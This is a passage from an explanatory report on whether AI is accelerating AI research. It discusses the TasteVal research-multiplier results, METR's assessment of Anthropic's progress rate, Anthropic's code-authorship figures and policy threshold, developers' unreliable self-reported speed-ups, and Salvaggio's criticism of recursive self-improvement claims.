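Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), compared with 0.03 for GPT-4, released in 2023. The multiplier of leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, and has since doubled about every three months (interval 1.7 to 5.0). Only the Researcher changes between runs, so the comparison resembles a swap test, although the Researchers weren't building their own successors.

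Another measure from the same runs, the quality of the models' final results relative to the expert's, doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no acceleration. The two measures can differ because scores usually rise slowly late in a run, so a small lead in quality can save many hours. The hours saved matter more if chips limit research, and the final results matter more if progress depends on finding better solutions than anyone has found so far.

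The tasks also favour models in some ways. Researchers normally received a clear validation score after each experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The best experts measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored smaller gains, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Models may therefore be more likely than these experts to mistake luck for improvement.

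None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions, so the result doesn't distinguish models from people. It may only show that combining and adapting known methods was enough for these tasks.

In one forecasting model, the probability of an explosion driven by better research judgement alone would rise from 51% to 88% if the trend continued and applied to research at AI companies. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. TasteVal uses one chip at a time and tasks that are quick to score, whereas companies run many large experiments at once.

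### METR's assessment of Anthropic

TasteVal measures what models can do in a controlled test, not whether AI has sped up research inside a company. The most detailed outside evidence on that comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and examining internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI.

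According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR measured progress using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and included models that Anthropic had not released.

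Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the earlier period, but it wouldn't be surprised if the factor were near 1.3 or 3. Other reasonable ways of analysing the index give results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that this difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

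Including the unreleased models changes the pattern as well as the size of the estimate. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the public models alone could fit a single jump, after which progress continued at its old rate. He thinks a single jump no longer explains the pattern once the internal models are included.

How much of the increase came from AI is harder to establish. METR guesses about 80%, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. If the pace doubled, AI would account for a rise from 1 to 1.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025.

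New training methods can speed up progress without AI doing more of the research. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models' scores improved two to three times as fast as those of other models. METR could not compare Anthropic with a version of the company that developed models without AI help, so it had to judge how much each cause contributed.

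Readers can't check much of that judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which important kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Its independence is less of a concern. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work. It does accept access and free use of models from AI companies.

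The assessment is good evidence that progress sped up, and reasonable evidence that AI was the main cause. It doesn't show that the loop has crossed the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, because a strength of 0.5 would also double the pace. Showing that gains compound would require evidence that better AI kept raising the pace while the number of people and chips stayed the same. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too.

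### Anthropic's figures and its policy threshold

Anthropic has published simpler measures of its own. According to *What does “recursive self-improvement” mean for the technology?*, Claude wrote more than four-fifths of the code that the company published in May 2026, up from a share in the "low single-digits" before its coding agent launched in February 2025. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

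Neither figure measures research progress. The first shows who writes the code, and it would be the same if Claude had only replaced typing that took people little time. The second measures the amount of code, some of which may be longer than necessary or written for ideas that fail.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, nevertheless argues that the eightfold increase in code implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's output. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every project needs the same mix of code and other work. Even if coding became instant, they could complete only twice as many projects and write only twice as much code. An eightfold increase therefore means they have changed how they work and found uses for much more code. Under one common economic formula, with code and other work contributing equally, their output would rise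 by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

The argument assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. A reader of Kwa's note gave a practical reason for doubt. Easier coding had let the reader's team test more product ideas, but the team found good ones about as often as before.

Anthropic's own estimates of the overall effect have been less clear. Its public August 2026 risk report stated that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

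The size of the speed-up matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the policy's early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because the threshold covers both expected and observed acceleration. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast, and it adds no new comparison of research before and after AI help.

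### Why developers' own estimates are weak evidence

Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them may not be reliable enough to fill the gap. METR tested such estimates in a 2025 trial. Sixteen experienced open-source developers supplied 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%. AI actually increased it by 19%, a figure that *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* also gives.

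The random assignment provided the control that Anthropic's figures lack. The developers thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower, even though they had just done the work.

The tools in that trial are long out of date, so its 19% slowdown doesn't measure how useful AI is now. In its progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) described new data on how AI was speeding up developers. By then, METR had trouble running the same kind of trial because many developers didn't want to do their tasks without AI. If developers withhold the tasks on which AI helps most, the trial will underestimate AI's benefit.

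The finding that people judged their own speed poorly is still relevant. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a survey of the company's staff provided little evidence about overall risk. It criticised the sample size and the wording of the questions, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. Inaccurate answers are also a problem for the estimate that the loop's strength is about 0.6, because Cunningham and colleagues based it on reported speed-ups. If engineers overstate how much AI helps them, the loop is weaker than estimated.

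Test scores can also overestimate how much usable work an AI agent has done. In research summarised in METR's *Notes* for March 2026, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written patches that passed SWE-bench's tests.

### Salvaggio's criticism

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that people are reading far too much into such results. The benchmarks behind METR's estimate mostly contain questions whose answers a computer can check, and developers train their models on this kind of question. Better scores don't necessarily mean that models are getting better at other parts of research, such as deciding which questions to ask.

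He adds that a closed loop is likely to converge on a narrow range of ideas, because copies of one model share the same training and so tend to make the same choices. He cites an experiment in which AI agents received research questions from unpublished papers and had to design and run their own studies. The researchers who wrote those papers graded the results. The agents could set up the experiments, but they chose hypotheses badly and persisted with approaches that had clearly failed.

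This is a modern form of Hall's inductive bias argument, and Hall also gave part of the answer. At AI companies, researchers choose the questions, notice when an approach has failed, and bring in ideas from elsewhere, while AI does a growing share of the other work. Because this isn't a closed loop, the team can speed up even if its AI would do badly alone. METR also limited its claim to well-specified tasks.

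The growth condition offers another reply. Cunningham and colleagues show that the loop needs only the abilities that improve AI algorithms. Much of that work is easy to check, because researchers can measure whether a training run reaches a given standard with less computing power. Improvements in models' skill at such tasks could therefore lead to further improvements for some time, even if models made little progress on work that is harder to check. TasteVal also provides some evidence that models can choose experiments well when someone else has set the goal.

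Salvaggio's criticism is much stronger against forecasts that go beyond this. He quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who predicted in November 2026 that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of months and the best experts in every field by 2030 or earlier. The first prediction requires models to choose research questions as well as answer them. The second requires progress on checkable problems to carry over to work that no program can grade. Cunningham and colleagues treat this carryover as a separate condition, and in their model algorithmic efficiency can keep accelerating even if broader abilities do not.
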